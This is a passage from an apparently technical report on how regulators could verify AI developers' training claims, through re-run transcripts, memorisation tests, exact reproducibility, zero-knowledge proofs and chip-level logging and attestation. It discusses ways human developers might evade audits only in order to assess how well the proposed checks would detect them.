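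One of Choi and colleagues' methods removes choices that a forger could exploit. Some attacks on proof-of-learning relied on convenient starting weights or on carefully selected or reordered data. The method therefore calculates the random seed from a hash of the entire dataset and uses it to set both the starting weights and the data order. Changing a single document produces a different seed and a completely different order. The developer can add its own random number to run several experiments on the same data, but it can't choose the resulting order.

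Another method relies on the way a model briefly overfits to what it has just seen. For a training document, Choi and colleagues calculate:

*memorisation = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on the document*

Memorisation of a document tends to be highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, then gradually declines. A verifier can sample documents from each segment, score them with the nearby checkpoints, and check whether memorisation peaks at the first checkpoint after that segment. If the developer invented a checkpoint by averaging two others, the peak is missing. If the developer joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, the later checkpoints show no memorisation of the earlier data.

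Scoring a document takes much less compute than training on it. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests, using 1% of the data, take 1.3% as much compute as the original run, and a verifier can apply them to every segment. In their main experiments, they trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens. The tests detected joined and averaged checkpoints, and could distinguish honestly reported segments from those that left out even a small part of the reported data.

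They also applied the memorisation test to published checkpoints from the Pythia family of models, the largest with 1 billion parameters. The pattern was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for using the test on frontier models hundreds of times larger. It was weaker near the end of training, when developers usually reduce the learning rate.

Memorisation tests can't reveal data that the developer left out of the transcript, because the verifier doesn't have those documents to score, but re-running the segment can. When Choi and colleagues added 5% computer code to one segment of ordinary web text, the weights from the re-run were noticeably further from the reported ones. Random checks would probably find such additions if the additions were spread through much of the training. A modest addition to a few segments could still go undetected, so it remains harder to verify that a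 run used only the declared data than to verify that it used that data.

### Making the repetition exact

If honest re-runs matched to the last digit, a verifier would not need to allow for small differences. Srivastava and colleagues achieve exact matches by training at higher precision than the final model needs and rounding after each intermediate calculation. The rounding usually removes small differences between chips, but sometimes two chips' results fall on either side of a rounding boundary, so one is rounded up and the other down. The developer therefore records which way it rounded results near a boundary, and the verifier rounds them the same way.

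In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, the auditor repeats the whole run. If the final hashes differ, the two sides compare earlier checkpoints to find where they first differ. A judge can then repeat just that part, which protects an honest developer from a mistaken or dishonest auditor. The method produced exact matches between three types of NVIDIA GPU when training ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) and fine-tuning GPT-2 (117 million parameters). It would be expensive for a frontier developer because it requires calculating with more digits, which slows the chips.

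*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) extends this way of settling disputes. In this scheme, a client gives the same job to two or more companies. If the results differ, a referee compares hashes of the companies' checkpoints to find the interval in which they diverged. The companies repeat that interval with more frequent checkpoints, and they and the referee continue in this way until they have narrowed the disagreement to a single training step, and then to a single operation within it. The referee performs only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the companies repeat less than 6% of the original job.

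The client gets the correct result if at least one company is honest. Frontier developers are unlikely to pay for a run twice so that a referee can compare the two, but the procedure could still help with sampled checks. If a regulator repeated a segment and got different weights, it could trace the disagreement to one operation and ask a third party to recalculate it. The developer could then not blame a failed check on the regulator's hardware.

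The referee needs honest companies to get identical results, so Arun and colleagues wrote software that performs the operations in the same order on every chip. The software slowed a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters by around 60% on one older GPU. Many of the researchers work for Gensyn, which is building a network for machine learning on other people's computers and so has a commercial interest in checking the work those computers do.

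Gensyn has since used this software for an entire pre-training run, which produced the 1.61-billion-parameter model OPEN-1B. Donaghy and colleagues trained it on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100s. They fixed the order of addition in every sum, including sums that combine results from different chips, and made the data order independent of the number of machines. Gensyn published the dataset, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can repeat a step of the 48-chip run on a single NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor, and check whether the result matches exactly. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues measured, one H100 would take about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step and 2.4 years to repeat the whole run. They hope many volunteers will share the work.

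The run was also realistic in that engineering problems broke it into seven parts and the software skipped ten weight updates after unusual batches of data. Each restart began from an earlier checkpoint, so Donaghy and colleagues could compare the hashes of the repeated steps with the originals. A frontier run has many more interruptions, and its transcript would have to record every restart and skipped update, or an honest developer would fail the check.

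Making training exactly repeatable slowed it considerably. On all 48 chips, OPEN-1B trained about five times more slowly than the same design in optimised standard software, or nearly seven times with the hashes included. At a fifth of its normal speed, a 74-day run like Llama 3.1 405B's would take just over a year. The 60% slowdown in the earlier test is probably a poor guide to large-scale training, because optimised code on newer chips is a much faster baseline. Donaghy and colleagues used 8-bit integers to limit the slowdown, which left the model's training loss about 0.2 higher than that of a comparison model trained in 16-bit format. OPEN-1B's loss on held-out text fell by the same amount between its first 50 billion tokens and its last.

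A verifier with the same kind of chip as the developer could avoid some of this overhead. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps in 16-bit format, on models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, and reproduced every digit of the results. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so the work took much less computation than pre-training a model of that size. In the same study, targeted checks on a 7-billion-parameter model rejected both false loss reports and skipped updates.

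*Hawkeye* could let the developer keep its fast software. Xia and colleagues report that it exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. The verifier would then do the extra work of imitating the developer's chips, but only for a small sample of segments.

| Work | Largest model tested | Type of training | What the verifier repeats | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
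| Jia and colleagues | ResNet-50, 23 million parameters | Image recognition | Segments with the largest updates | Later papers forged transcripts |
| Choi and colleagues | Pythia, 1 billion (memorisation test only) | Pre-training | Suspicious or random segments | Can miss small additions of data |
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-2, 117 million | Fine-tuning | The whole run | Needs higher-precision training |
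| Arun and colleagues | Llama, about 1 billion (speed test) | Training and inference | One disputed operation | At least two companies must do the job |
| Donaghy and colleagues | OPEN-1B, 1.61 billion | Pre-training | Any step | About five times slower |
| Xia and colleagues | 14 billion | LoRA fine-tuning | Sampled steps | Few trainable weights |

The largest of these pre-training runs, OPEN-1B, was tiny by frontier standards. By the short formula, it took about 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly one ten-thousandth as much as Llama 3.1 405B. A single segment in the sampling example is that size, and the verifier would have to repeat 300 such segments.

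### Checking a run in progress

Xia and colleagues finalize their record only after the last training step, but a developer could commit to its transcript during training. Each time it saved a checkpoint, it would send the verifier a record containing the step number, the number of tokens processed, a hash of the data used since the previous checkpoint, and a signed, time-stamped hash of the checkpoint itself. Each record would also contain a hash of the previous one, so the developer couldn't alter an old record without changing all the later ones.

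The verifier could then draw segments at random every week. It must do this after receiving the hashes, when the developer can no longer change the segments. In Xia and colleagues' full design, the random numbers come from a public source that neither side controls, although their prototype generated them locally.

A 74-day run with 10,000 segments produces about 950 a week. By checking 28 of them each week, the verifier would have about a 95% chance of catching a weekly report in which 10% of the segments were false. Over the whole run, it would have the same chance of catching the developer if 1% of all segments were false, and the checks would still use 3% of the compute.

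This would be a strong test of exaggerated progress. In the earlier example, a developer claimed to have processed 12 trillion tokens when it had probably processed 8.4 trillion. To support the claim, it would have to supply checkpoints for 3.6 trillion tokens of training that never took place, so 30% of its segments would be false. If each check reliably detects a false segment, ten random checks would find at least one 97% of the time.

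Understated progress is harder to detect. A time-stamp shows that a checkpoint existed by a certain date, but the developer might have made it weeks earlier. The developer could train ahead in secret and send the hashes on a slower schedule, or keep training through an announced pause and release the results afterwards. Re-running the segments wouldn't reveal this, because the steps would be genuine.

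A verifier could make this much harder by sending the developer a new random number each week and requiring it to use that number to shuffle the next week's data. If the number arrived on a Monday, a checkpoint that depended on it could not have existed before then. During a pause, the verifier would withhold the number, and any training the developer did in the meantime would have the wrong data order. Choi and colleagues already allow a new seed for each batch of data when the full dataset isn't available at the start, but their seed comes from the developer's own data and random number. Weekly numbers from the verifier are an untested extension of their idea.

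A cheaper check is to score the checkpoints on the verifier's own text, as a verifier could do with OpenAI's perplexity measure. If the developer has reported a loss on a particular test, the verifier can also run that test and should get almost the same figure. Results from OPEN-1B show how informative the loss is at different stages:

| Tokens processed | Loss on held-out text | Average training loss |
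|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 3.09 | 3.46 |
| 50 billion | 2.78 | 2.76 |
| 100 billion | 2.70 | 2.64 |
| 200 billion | 2.63 | 2.61 |
| 250 billion | 2.61 | 2.66 |
| 300 billion | 2.60 | 2.56 |
| 400 billion | 2.58 | 2.60 |

The training loss goes up and down with the mixture of data, so it is a poor measure of progress. Donaghy and colleagues always measured the held-out loss on the same text, so it fell at every reported checkpoint. But the decline slowed, from 0.46 between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens to only 0.05 over the second half of the run. A verifier could easily tell an early checkpoint from a late one, but would struggle to tell whether a run was 75% or 90% complete.

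Memorisation is likely to be more useful at that stage. If the developer says it has just finished a stretch of data, the verifier can test whether the new checkpoint has overfitted to documents from that stretch. This links the checkpoint to a position in the data as well as to a general level of ability. The signal weakens as the learning rate falls, so verifying the last part of the run would still depend mainly on re-running segments.

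### Reinforcement learning

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 mainly concerned RL, where transcripts are harder to check. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to RL, because the developer can't fix the order of the data before the model has generated it. The tests in the table involved pre-training, fine-tuning and image recognition.

A transcript of an RL run would need to include every attempt the model made and the score each attempt received. With these, a verifier could repeat the weight updates much as it does in pre-training. It would also have to check that the model produced the attempts, by generating them again from the same checkpoint and seeds. The repetition must be exact, because a tiny difference in probability can change one token and then everything that follows. If the model used tools, the transcript would also need the tools' responses, because a website may return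 something different the next time.

Discarded attempts also make claims about compute harder to verify. In the earlier example, where the model generates ten tokens for each one it trains on, the nine discarded tokens account for about 70% of the run's operations but have no direct effect on the weights. If a developer omitted them from the transcript, the verifier could still repeat every weight update correctly. To count them, the verifier would need the job logs or measurements from the chips.

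### Training outside the transcript

Even a perfect transcript covers only the run the developer declared. A verifier can use it to establish the number of parameters and tokens processed, and from these a minimum amount of compute, without relying on the developer's figure for GPU-hours. The transcript doesn't show how much compute went into writing synthetic data or training a teacher model, or what the developer's other chips were doing.

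A developer could pause the declared run, copy a checkpoint, and continue training the copy in another data centre. If it later moved the improved weights back into the declared run, that run would contain a segment that the verifier couldn't reproduce. If it released the copy as a separate product, the verifier could catch the substitution by comparing the released weights with the last committed checkpoint. This comparison takes little compute, but the weights may also differ for legitimate reasons, such as the developer compressing them to run faster. If the developer used the copy only internally, the verifier couldn't detect the extra training from the transcript.

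Re-running also requires far more access than outside evaluators have now. The verifier needs the weights, the code and at least some of the training data, whereas METR's agreement with Anthropic excludes even the model's architecture. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so the developer's secrets never leave it. A cryptographic proof could avoid disclosure altogether, but generating one takes much more computation.

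The isolated cluster needs suitable chips as well. Anthropic trains on hardware from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD, and a verifier may be unable to buy all of it. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could then rerun the chosen segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints more often. The verifier would choose one of the shorter segments between these checkpoints, and the two sides would repeat the process until a segment was small enough for the verifier to rerun itself.

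## Cryptographic proofs of training

A verifier who re-runs part of a training run needs the developer's weights, code and some of its data. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could keep all three to itself. Such a proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the underlying data. The developer would publish commitments to its dataset, its training code, its starting weights and its final weights, and then prove a statement such as:

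*The developer holds data, code and weights that match these four commitments, and running the code on the data for 1,000 steps turns the starting weights into the final weights.*

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the properties that a cryptographic proof of training needs. An honest developer must always be able to produce a proof that passes (completeness). A dishonest developer must have only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted (soundness). The verifier must learn nothing except that the statement is true (zero knowledge). Checking the proof should also take far less work than the original computation (succinctness), so a regulator wouldn't need its own GPU cluster.

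### Why one matrix multiplication is expensive to prove

To produce a proof, the developer translates the computation into equations and shows that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. The cryptographic work for each equation takes much longer than the arithmetic the equation describes.

Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) estimates how much work it would take to prove one such multiplication in Llama 3.1 405B. The first matrix has 2,048 rows and 16,384 columns, and the second has 16,384 of each. Each of the 33.6 million entries in the result is a sum of 16,384 products, so the multiplication takes about 550 billion multiply-and-add steps. At the speed Meta reported, one H100 GPU would finish in about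 3 milliseconds.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that each of those steps needs about 90 equations, or 5 × 10¹³ in total. They assume that one GPU can prove a million equations per second. At that rate, a single GPU would need about 19 months to prove 3 milliseconds of work.

For whole numbers there is a well-known shortcut, Freivalds' algorithm. Suppose a developer claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*. The verifier chooses a random list of numbers *r*, multiplies *B* by *r* and then *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *r*:

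*A(Br) = Cr*

If *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), then *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With *r* = (1, 2), both sides equal (63, 143). If the developer had reported 23 instead of 22, the right-hand side would have been (65, 143). For the multiplication in Llama, this check takes about 1,600 times fewer steps than multiplying the matrices again. Many proof systems for neural networks use a related technique called sumcheck.

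The shortcut fails for the floating-point numbers that AI chips use in training. The two sides of the equation involve adding numbers in different orders, so rounding can make them differ slightly even when *C* is exactly what the GPU produced, and the check would reject an honest developer. Allowing a small difference might help, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that nobody yet has a limit tight enough to distinguish rounding errors from cheating.

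Floating-point arithmetic also explains the 90 equations. Proof systems work with whole numbers that wrap around to zero at a large prime, and they can express multiplying two whole numbers in roughly one equation. A floating-point number has a sign, a string of digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. The equations must therefore cover multiplying the digits, adding the exponents, aligning the product with the running total, and rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a range of 50 to 150 equations, depending on the implementation.

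Whole numbers also need care, because the proof's arithmetic wraps around at a fixed value. If that value were 7, then 15 and 1 would count as equal, and a prover could claim that 3 × 5 = 1. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) addresses this by also proving that every intermediate result is too small to wrap around.

Most designers have avoided floating-point arithmetic by converting the model to whole numbers and proving the converted model's computations. That can work for inference, because a company can serve the converted model to its customers. It works less well for a training run that used floating-point numbers, because the proof would cover a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed.

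### Earlier proofs of training

The first practical protocols covered simple statistical models such as logistic regression. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) wrote in *zkDL* that they knew of no earlier zero-knowledge proof of training that could handle networks with a million parameters. Their design handled image networks with tens of millions of parameters. It combined proofs from different layers and training steps without following the order of training.

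Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of the image-recognition network VGG-11, according to Liang and colleagues. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 1.15 million steps. Even if each step were as small as one of VGG-11's, proving them one after another at Kaizen's speed would take about 33 years. Liang and colleagues also cite a proof that took around 100 hours. It showed that training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, had protected the privacy of individual records.

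In 2026, VeriLoRA handled language models with up to 13 billion parameters, taking about 250 seconds per step on one GPU. It proves only LoRA fine-tuning, one batch of data at a time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving full training with existing methods would make training cost about 500,000 times as much.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of this computation by having the developer prove how well a checkpoint performs instead of how it was trained. The developer commits to the checkpoint, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on that text without revealing the weights. The computation required doesn't depend on the length of the training run. For the operations their prototype covers, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on sequences of 512 tokens.

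An auditor could use a cryptographic proof of a model's loss to follow a training run's progress without receiving a checkpoint. Like other loss measurements, the proof would reveal little about progress late in the run, and it would not show how many FLOP the developer had spent.

### A design for frontier pre-training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the high estimates reflect how earlier systems worked, and that proofs of frontier training are possible. Their design proves samples of the floating-point computation and ties them to records made during training. It applies to the pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

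Before training, the developer writes a specification of one training step, including every layer, the number formats, the order of additions and the random seeds. It then publishes a single hash committing to this specification, the dataset and the starting weights. For the dataset and weights, it builds a Merkle tree by hashing each piece of data, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. To show later that a piece was one of a billion in the tree, it needs only that piece and about 30 hashes.

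The auditor never sees the specification. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that outsiders could infer only the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in each layer at every step. The developer publishes the hash-tree roots in a hash chain, as it could with the checkpoints of a transcript. But a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for training that never took place. To detect this, the auditor uses network taps or special network cards to hash the messages that servers send each other. If a sampled value crossed the network, its hash must match both the developer's record and the auditor's.

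The design uses these records in three kinds of proof:

- At the start, the auditor picks random documents from the committed dataset. The developer runs one full step on them from the committed starting weights and proves that it followed the specification. This shows that the specification describes software that really runs on the cluster.
- During the run, the auditor picks steps for the developer to prove. The developer reloads the weights, repeats the step on its own GPUs and passes the intermediate results to a public checking program, which runs inside the proof system.
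- For policy rules, the developer commits in advance to limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP or no RL phase. Each step proof adds the FLOP of that step to a running total and shows that the total is still within the limit.

The checking program confirms that the intermediate results match the hashes from training, then recalculates a random sample of entries instead of repeating the whole step. With 4,605 entries sampled from each matrix, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of a matrix's entries is about 1 in 10²⁰. For the multiplication described earlier, this method would cut the estimated proving time on one GPU from 19 months to under two hours.

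A developer could exceed a FLOP limit by using a larger model, more data or more steps than it declared. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that all three are fairly easy to detect on a monitored cluster. The weights of a wider model don't fit the declared shape. If the developer trains on twice the declared data, half its steps use documents outside the commitment, so seven random checks would find at least one of those steps 99% of the time. If it trains for longer than declared, the auditor counts more rounds of network messages than there are steps in the chain. The researchers estimate that checking a FLOP limit this way would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a run like Llama 3.1 405B.

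Checking during the run is harder to organise than checking afterwards. The auditor must keep its choice of steps secret until the developer has published the hashes, but the developer must still have the weights for those steps when it learns which ones were chosen. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest storing the weights from the latest 100 steps, which takes 81 terabytes. At the pace of the Llama run, 100 steps last about nine minutes, so the auditor would have to name its steps within that time. Otherwise, the developer would have to store far more weights or recreate old steps from checkpoints.

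### What exists and what is an estimate

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested parts of the training side, but all their figures for proving are estimates.

| Part of the design | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from making training exactly repeatable | 1.6% to 8.2% | Measured on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and eight H100s |
| Slowdown from hashing intermediate results | 1.6% to 3.3% | Trial software; they expect 0.5% to 1.5% from a better version |
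| Proof of a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication | About 20 seconds on 1,024 GPUs, or $12 | Estimated |
| Proof of a whole training step | About 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, or $14,000 | Estimated |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Estimated |

The slowdown is much smaller than OPEN-1B's fivefold slowdown because the training only has to be repeatable on the same kind of chip. But engineers must write a separate set of equations for the arithmetic of each kind of chip a developer uses.

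The slowdown also grew with the length of the text, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192. The higher figure is more relevant to the Llama run, which mostly used sequences of about 8,192 tokens. Larger models split each multiplication among the chips in a server, which creates a problem that the test avoided. The repeatable settings reduce the bandwidth for large messages between those chips by at least 64%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom software to solve this.

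They list 13 open problems and consider the riskiest to be that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. They would start with a model of only a million parameters, and if that failed for a fundamental reason, they would have to redesign the protocol. Another problem is that chips occasionally make undetected errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times in a run the size of Llama's. These errors could cause an honest developer to fail a check or give a dishonest one an excuse for its changes.

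The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, RL or runs spread over several data centres, all of which frontier developers use. For RL, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would begin with tasks that a fixed rule can score, such as whether a program passes its tests. Their 36-month timeline would end in mid-2029 and depends on several research fields making progress together. They chose this route partly because they expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years.

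### Who would pay for the proofs

The "single-digit-percent" overhead in the abstract refers to training, where Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate it at about 2% to 10%, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Generating the proof is a separate expense. Only the developer can generate it without handing over secrets, because the proof system needs the actual weights and intermediate results. The auditor can check the finished proof, which is about 200 kilobytes, in milliseconds on a laptop.

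Proving a mixture of 10,000 cheap challenges, 600 medium ones and 10 whole training steps would cost an estimated $326,000, or about 0.3% of the training budget. This mixture would be good at detecting widespread falsehoods but weaker against subtle ones. To be very likely to catch a developer that had altered 1% of steps, the auditor might need proofs of 500 to 1,000 whole steps. These would cost $7 million to $14 million, possibly more than all the scheme's costs on the training side.

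Even these figures are probably too low for a real run, because the estimate for a whole step assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens. Meta's batches grew from 4 million tokens to 16 million, and each entry in a weight update combines contributions from the whole batch. If the proof checked the same number of entries over 16 million tokens, it would cost more than 200 times as much, or about $3 million per step. The auditor could sample the batch as well, but that would make it more likely to miss a small change.

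Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' cost summary expresses both expenses as shares of the training budget, so in effect the developer pays. A regulator could reimburse the developer, but would still depend on it to set aside the GPUs. At the estimated speed, proving one whole step of 2,048 tokens would occupy 1,024 GPUs for most of a working day.

### FlashProve and the measured cost of proving inference

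On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype with measurements of the resources that proofs require for a very large model. It proves inference rather than training. A company commits to a model's weights and then proves that this model produced a particular reply. Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token.

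Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that one H100 proved about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load.

FlashProve proves inference in an average of about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens when it handles requests in batches. Until recently, proving inference was much slower. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Jois, Kayman and Ozdemir, 2026) reported that existing systems could take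 hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters.

FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses whole numbers and 4-bit weights and doesn't behave exactly like the original. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers compared this version with 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference, and none matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. A company that wanted to prove its exact replies would therefore have to serve the whole-number version.

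Solberg reports a similar overhead for his own system, Sable. On models with about 30 billion parameters, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the same whole-number calculation. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and he estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights.

At these ratios, any proof of training will have to rely on samples. If proving training had the same overhead as proving inference with FlashProve, proving the whole Llama run would take at least 2.2 billion GPU-hours, compared with 31 million for the run. Proving only 3% of it would take two to three times as much GPU time as the entire run, while re-running the same 3% would take about 3% of the run's compute. The overhead would probably be higher for training than for inference, because training adds the backward pass, the weight update and floating-point arithmetic.

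Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that Freivalds' algorithm could be used if models were trained with integers, but they know of no frontier model whose pre-training uses only integers. The much smaller OPEN-1B used 8-bit integers in training, which raised its training loss.

Inference proofs could also help check the attempts that a model generates in RL. FlashProve can't do this yet, because it only covers requests of up to 1,024 tokens and doesn't check random sampling, which RL uses to get different attempts at the same task. Sable does check sampling and has proved sequences of 16,384 tokens.

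The software also needs checking. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound and zero-knowledge. But according to Help Net Security, the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the fast software describe the same system. Infobae adds that the time a proof takes could reveal something about the weights. A system for proving training would be more complicated, and an error in it could let a false proof pass unnoticed.

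### What a valid proof leaves open

A commitment to a dataset fixes which data the developer used but doesn't show where they came from. If a developer says its dataset contains only licensed books and commits to one that includes pirated copies, the proof of training will still be valid. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on a random sample of the committed data and proving that it flags less than a certain share. This could work for content that a classifier recognises easily, but the text of a book doesn't show whether the publisher gave permission.

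The starting weights create a similar problem for claims about compute. If they came from a model the developer had secretly trained, the running total would be correct for the declared run but far lower than all the compute used to train the model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave proof of the weights' origin to a later version. One remedy would be for the developer to generate the weights from a seed based on the committed data, as Choi and colleagues propose for transcripts, and prove that it had done so.

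A proof about one run also cannot show that there are no others. The auditor's network records cover only the cluster where the auditor has installed equipment, so, as with a transcript, the developer could copy a checkpoint and continue training it elsewhere.

A proof of inference could expose some of these cases. The developer would prove that it serves customers a model with the weights from the last committed checkpoint, and that it converted those weights to whole numbers correctly. This would catch a developer that sold the secretly trained copy under the declared model's name, but not one that used the copy only internally.

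## Logging and attestation built into chips

If a developer copies a checkpoint and secretly trains it in another data centre, the declared run's transcript and proofs won't show it. But the secret training needs thousands of AI chips, which hold the model's weights in memory during training. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that AI chips should occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they hold. An inspector could then discover a large undeclared run by examining a random sample of chips.

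### Shavit's design

The design combines logging on the chips, transcripts that developers must keep, and a register of who owns each chip.

A frontier model is too large for one chip's memory, so developers split its weights into pieces called shards and put them on different chips. At random moments, the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) would pause the chip, copy its shard to the developer's storage and calculate a hash of the shard. The chip would keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the verifier trusts. The random timing stops a developer from swapping in other weights just before each copy is made. An inspector who later asks for the shard can check it against the hash.

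For each hash of model weights that an inspector finds, the developer must supply the transcript of the training that produced those weights. The verifier can check the compute, data and training method by re-running parts of the transcript on a cluster that both sides trust. Developers would have to keep transcripts of small runs as well as large ones, because nobody can tell from a single shard how big a run it came from. The verifier would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

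Inspectors would use the register to learn which chips exist and where to find them. Shavit proposes starting the register at the factories. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the sizes used for efficient AI training. Monitors would count the chips at each factory, follow them through cutting and packaging, and record each chip's serial number and first owner. Owners would report any later sale or loss.

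An inspector checks the chip's serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. A developer that didn't want inspectors in its data centre could remove the server's storage drives and send the server to a neutral site.

Snapshots could also help check whether a developer had paused a training run as announced, because unlike a count of busy chips, they identify the weights a chip was holding. If the trusted server recorded when each hash arrived, an inspector could pick hashes from the pause and ask the developer to account for them. A hash that matched weights from a step after the announced stopping point would show that training had continued.

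Reinforcement learning would also be partly visible, because the chips that generate a model's attempts hold its weights, but the transcripts of these training runs would still be harder to check.

### How many chips to inspect

The odds work as they do for random segments of a transcript. If a run uses 2% of all registered chips, 150 random inspections have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of finding at least one of them. The number of inspections needed hardly depends on the total number of chips, so about 150 are enough whether the run uses 200 chips out of 10,000 or 20,000 out of a million.

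This assumes that every chip in the run logged at least one snapshot of it. Shavit's examples use an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days. At that rate, about 5% of chips would have no snapshot after 30 days of training, and the chance of detection would fall slightly, to 94%. After only ten days, 37% of chips would have no snapshot, and the chance of detection would be 85%. More frequent snapshots would help early in a run, but each one briefly stops a chip, and thousands of other chips may have to wait for it.

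Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of a given size within 30 days:

| Training run | FLOP | Inspections a year if the owner has 100,000 chips | Inspections a year for 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected 280-billion-parameter model | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
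| Projected 1-trillion-parameter model | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

Training the 280-billion-parameter model takes almost exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold. To catch a run of that size, inspectors would have to examine about 63 of the owner's 100,000 chips each month. Shavit assumes the chips are H100s working at full speed, so the run would occupy about 3,800 of them for 30 days. At a more realistic utilisation of 40%, the run would need about 9,600 chips, which would make it easier to find.

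For a worldwide scheme, Shavit imagined 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one person could inspect 1,000 chips a year, the scheme would need 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 nuclear inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employed in 2021. More or faster chips would require proportionally more inspections, because a run of a given size would occupy a smaller share of the world's chips.

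A snapshot taken before a run crosses a legal threshold doesn't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. Shavit's figures therefore apply to runs that reach at least twice the stated size. To catch a run before it reaches the threshold, the verifier would have to look for runs a fraction of the threshold's size and inspect chips continually, which takes more inspections.

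The scheme's biggest gap is that it would not cover every chip. Scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish this work from training. Until someone solves that problem, some chips would have to be exempt, and the verifier could rule out undeclared runs only on the rest. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use by 2023, many without the necessary security features. Several owners could also contribute a few chips each to a shared run, so an international verifier would have to sample chips across all owners as if they belonged to one.

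### What today's chips can attest

Shavit's snapshots are a proposal, but some current chips can already produce a signed report about themselves. The technique, called remote attestation, is part of confidential computing, in which hardware encrypts and isolates a job so that other people with access to the machine can't read it. Before sending secret data to a distant chip, a customer wants to know that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. On NVIDIA's chips, attestation works roughly as follows:

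1. Each chip holds a secret key and a certificate that links the key to NVIDIA.
2. The chip measures its firmware and configuration, producing hashes of what it is running.
3. It signs these measurements with its key.
4. A verification service checks the signature and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values for that firmware. It then returns a pass or a fail.

NVIDIA offers this check through Fleet Intelligence, a data-centre monitoring service that runs it daily or on demand. The service can attest Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

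If a chip passes attestation, the verifier knows that it is a genuine NVIDIA product with approved firmware and settings. The attestation report contains no information about the training run, such as its FLOP count, dataset, model or step number, and doesn't identify the other chips working on the same job. An idle chip and a chip in the middle of a frontier run could both pass with the same measurements.

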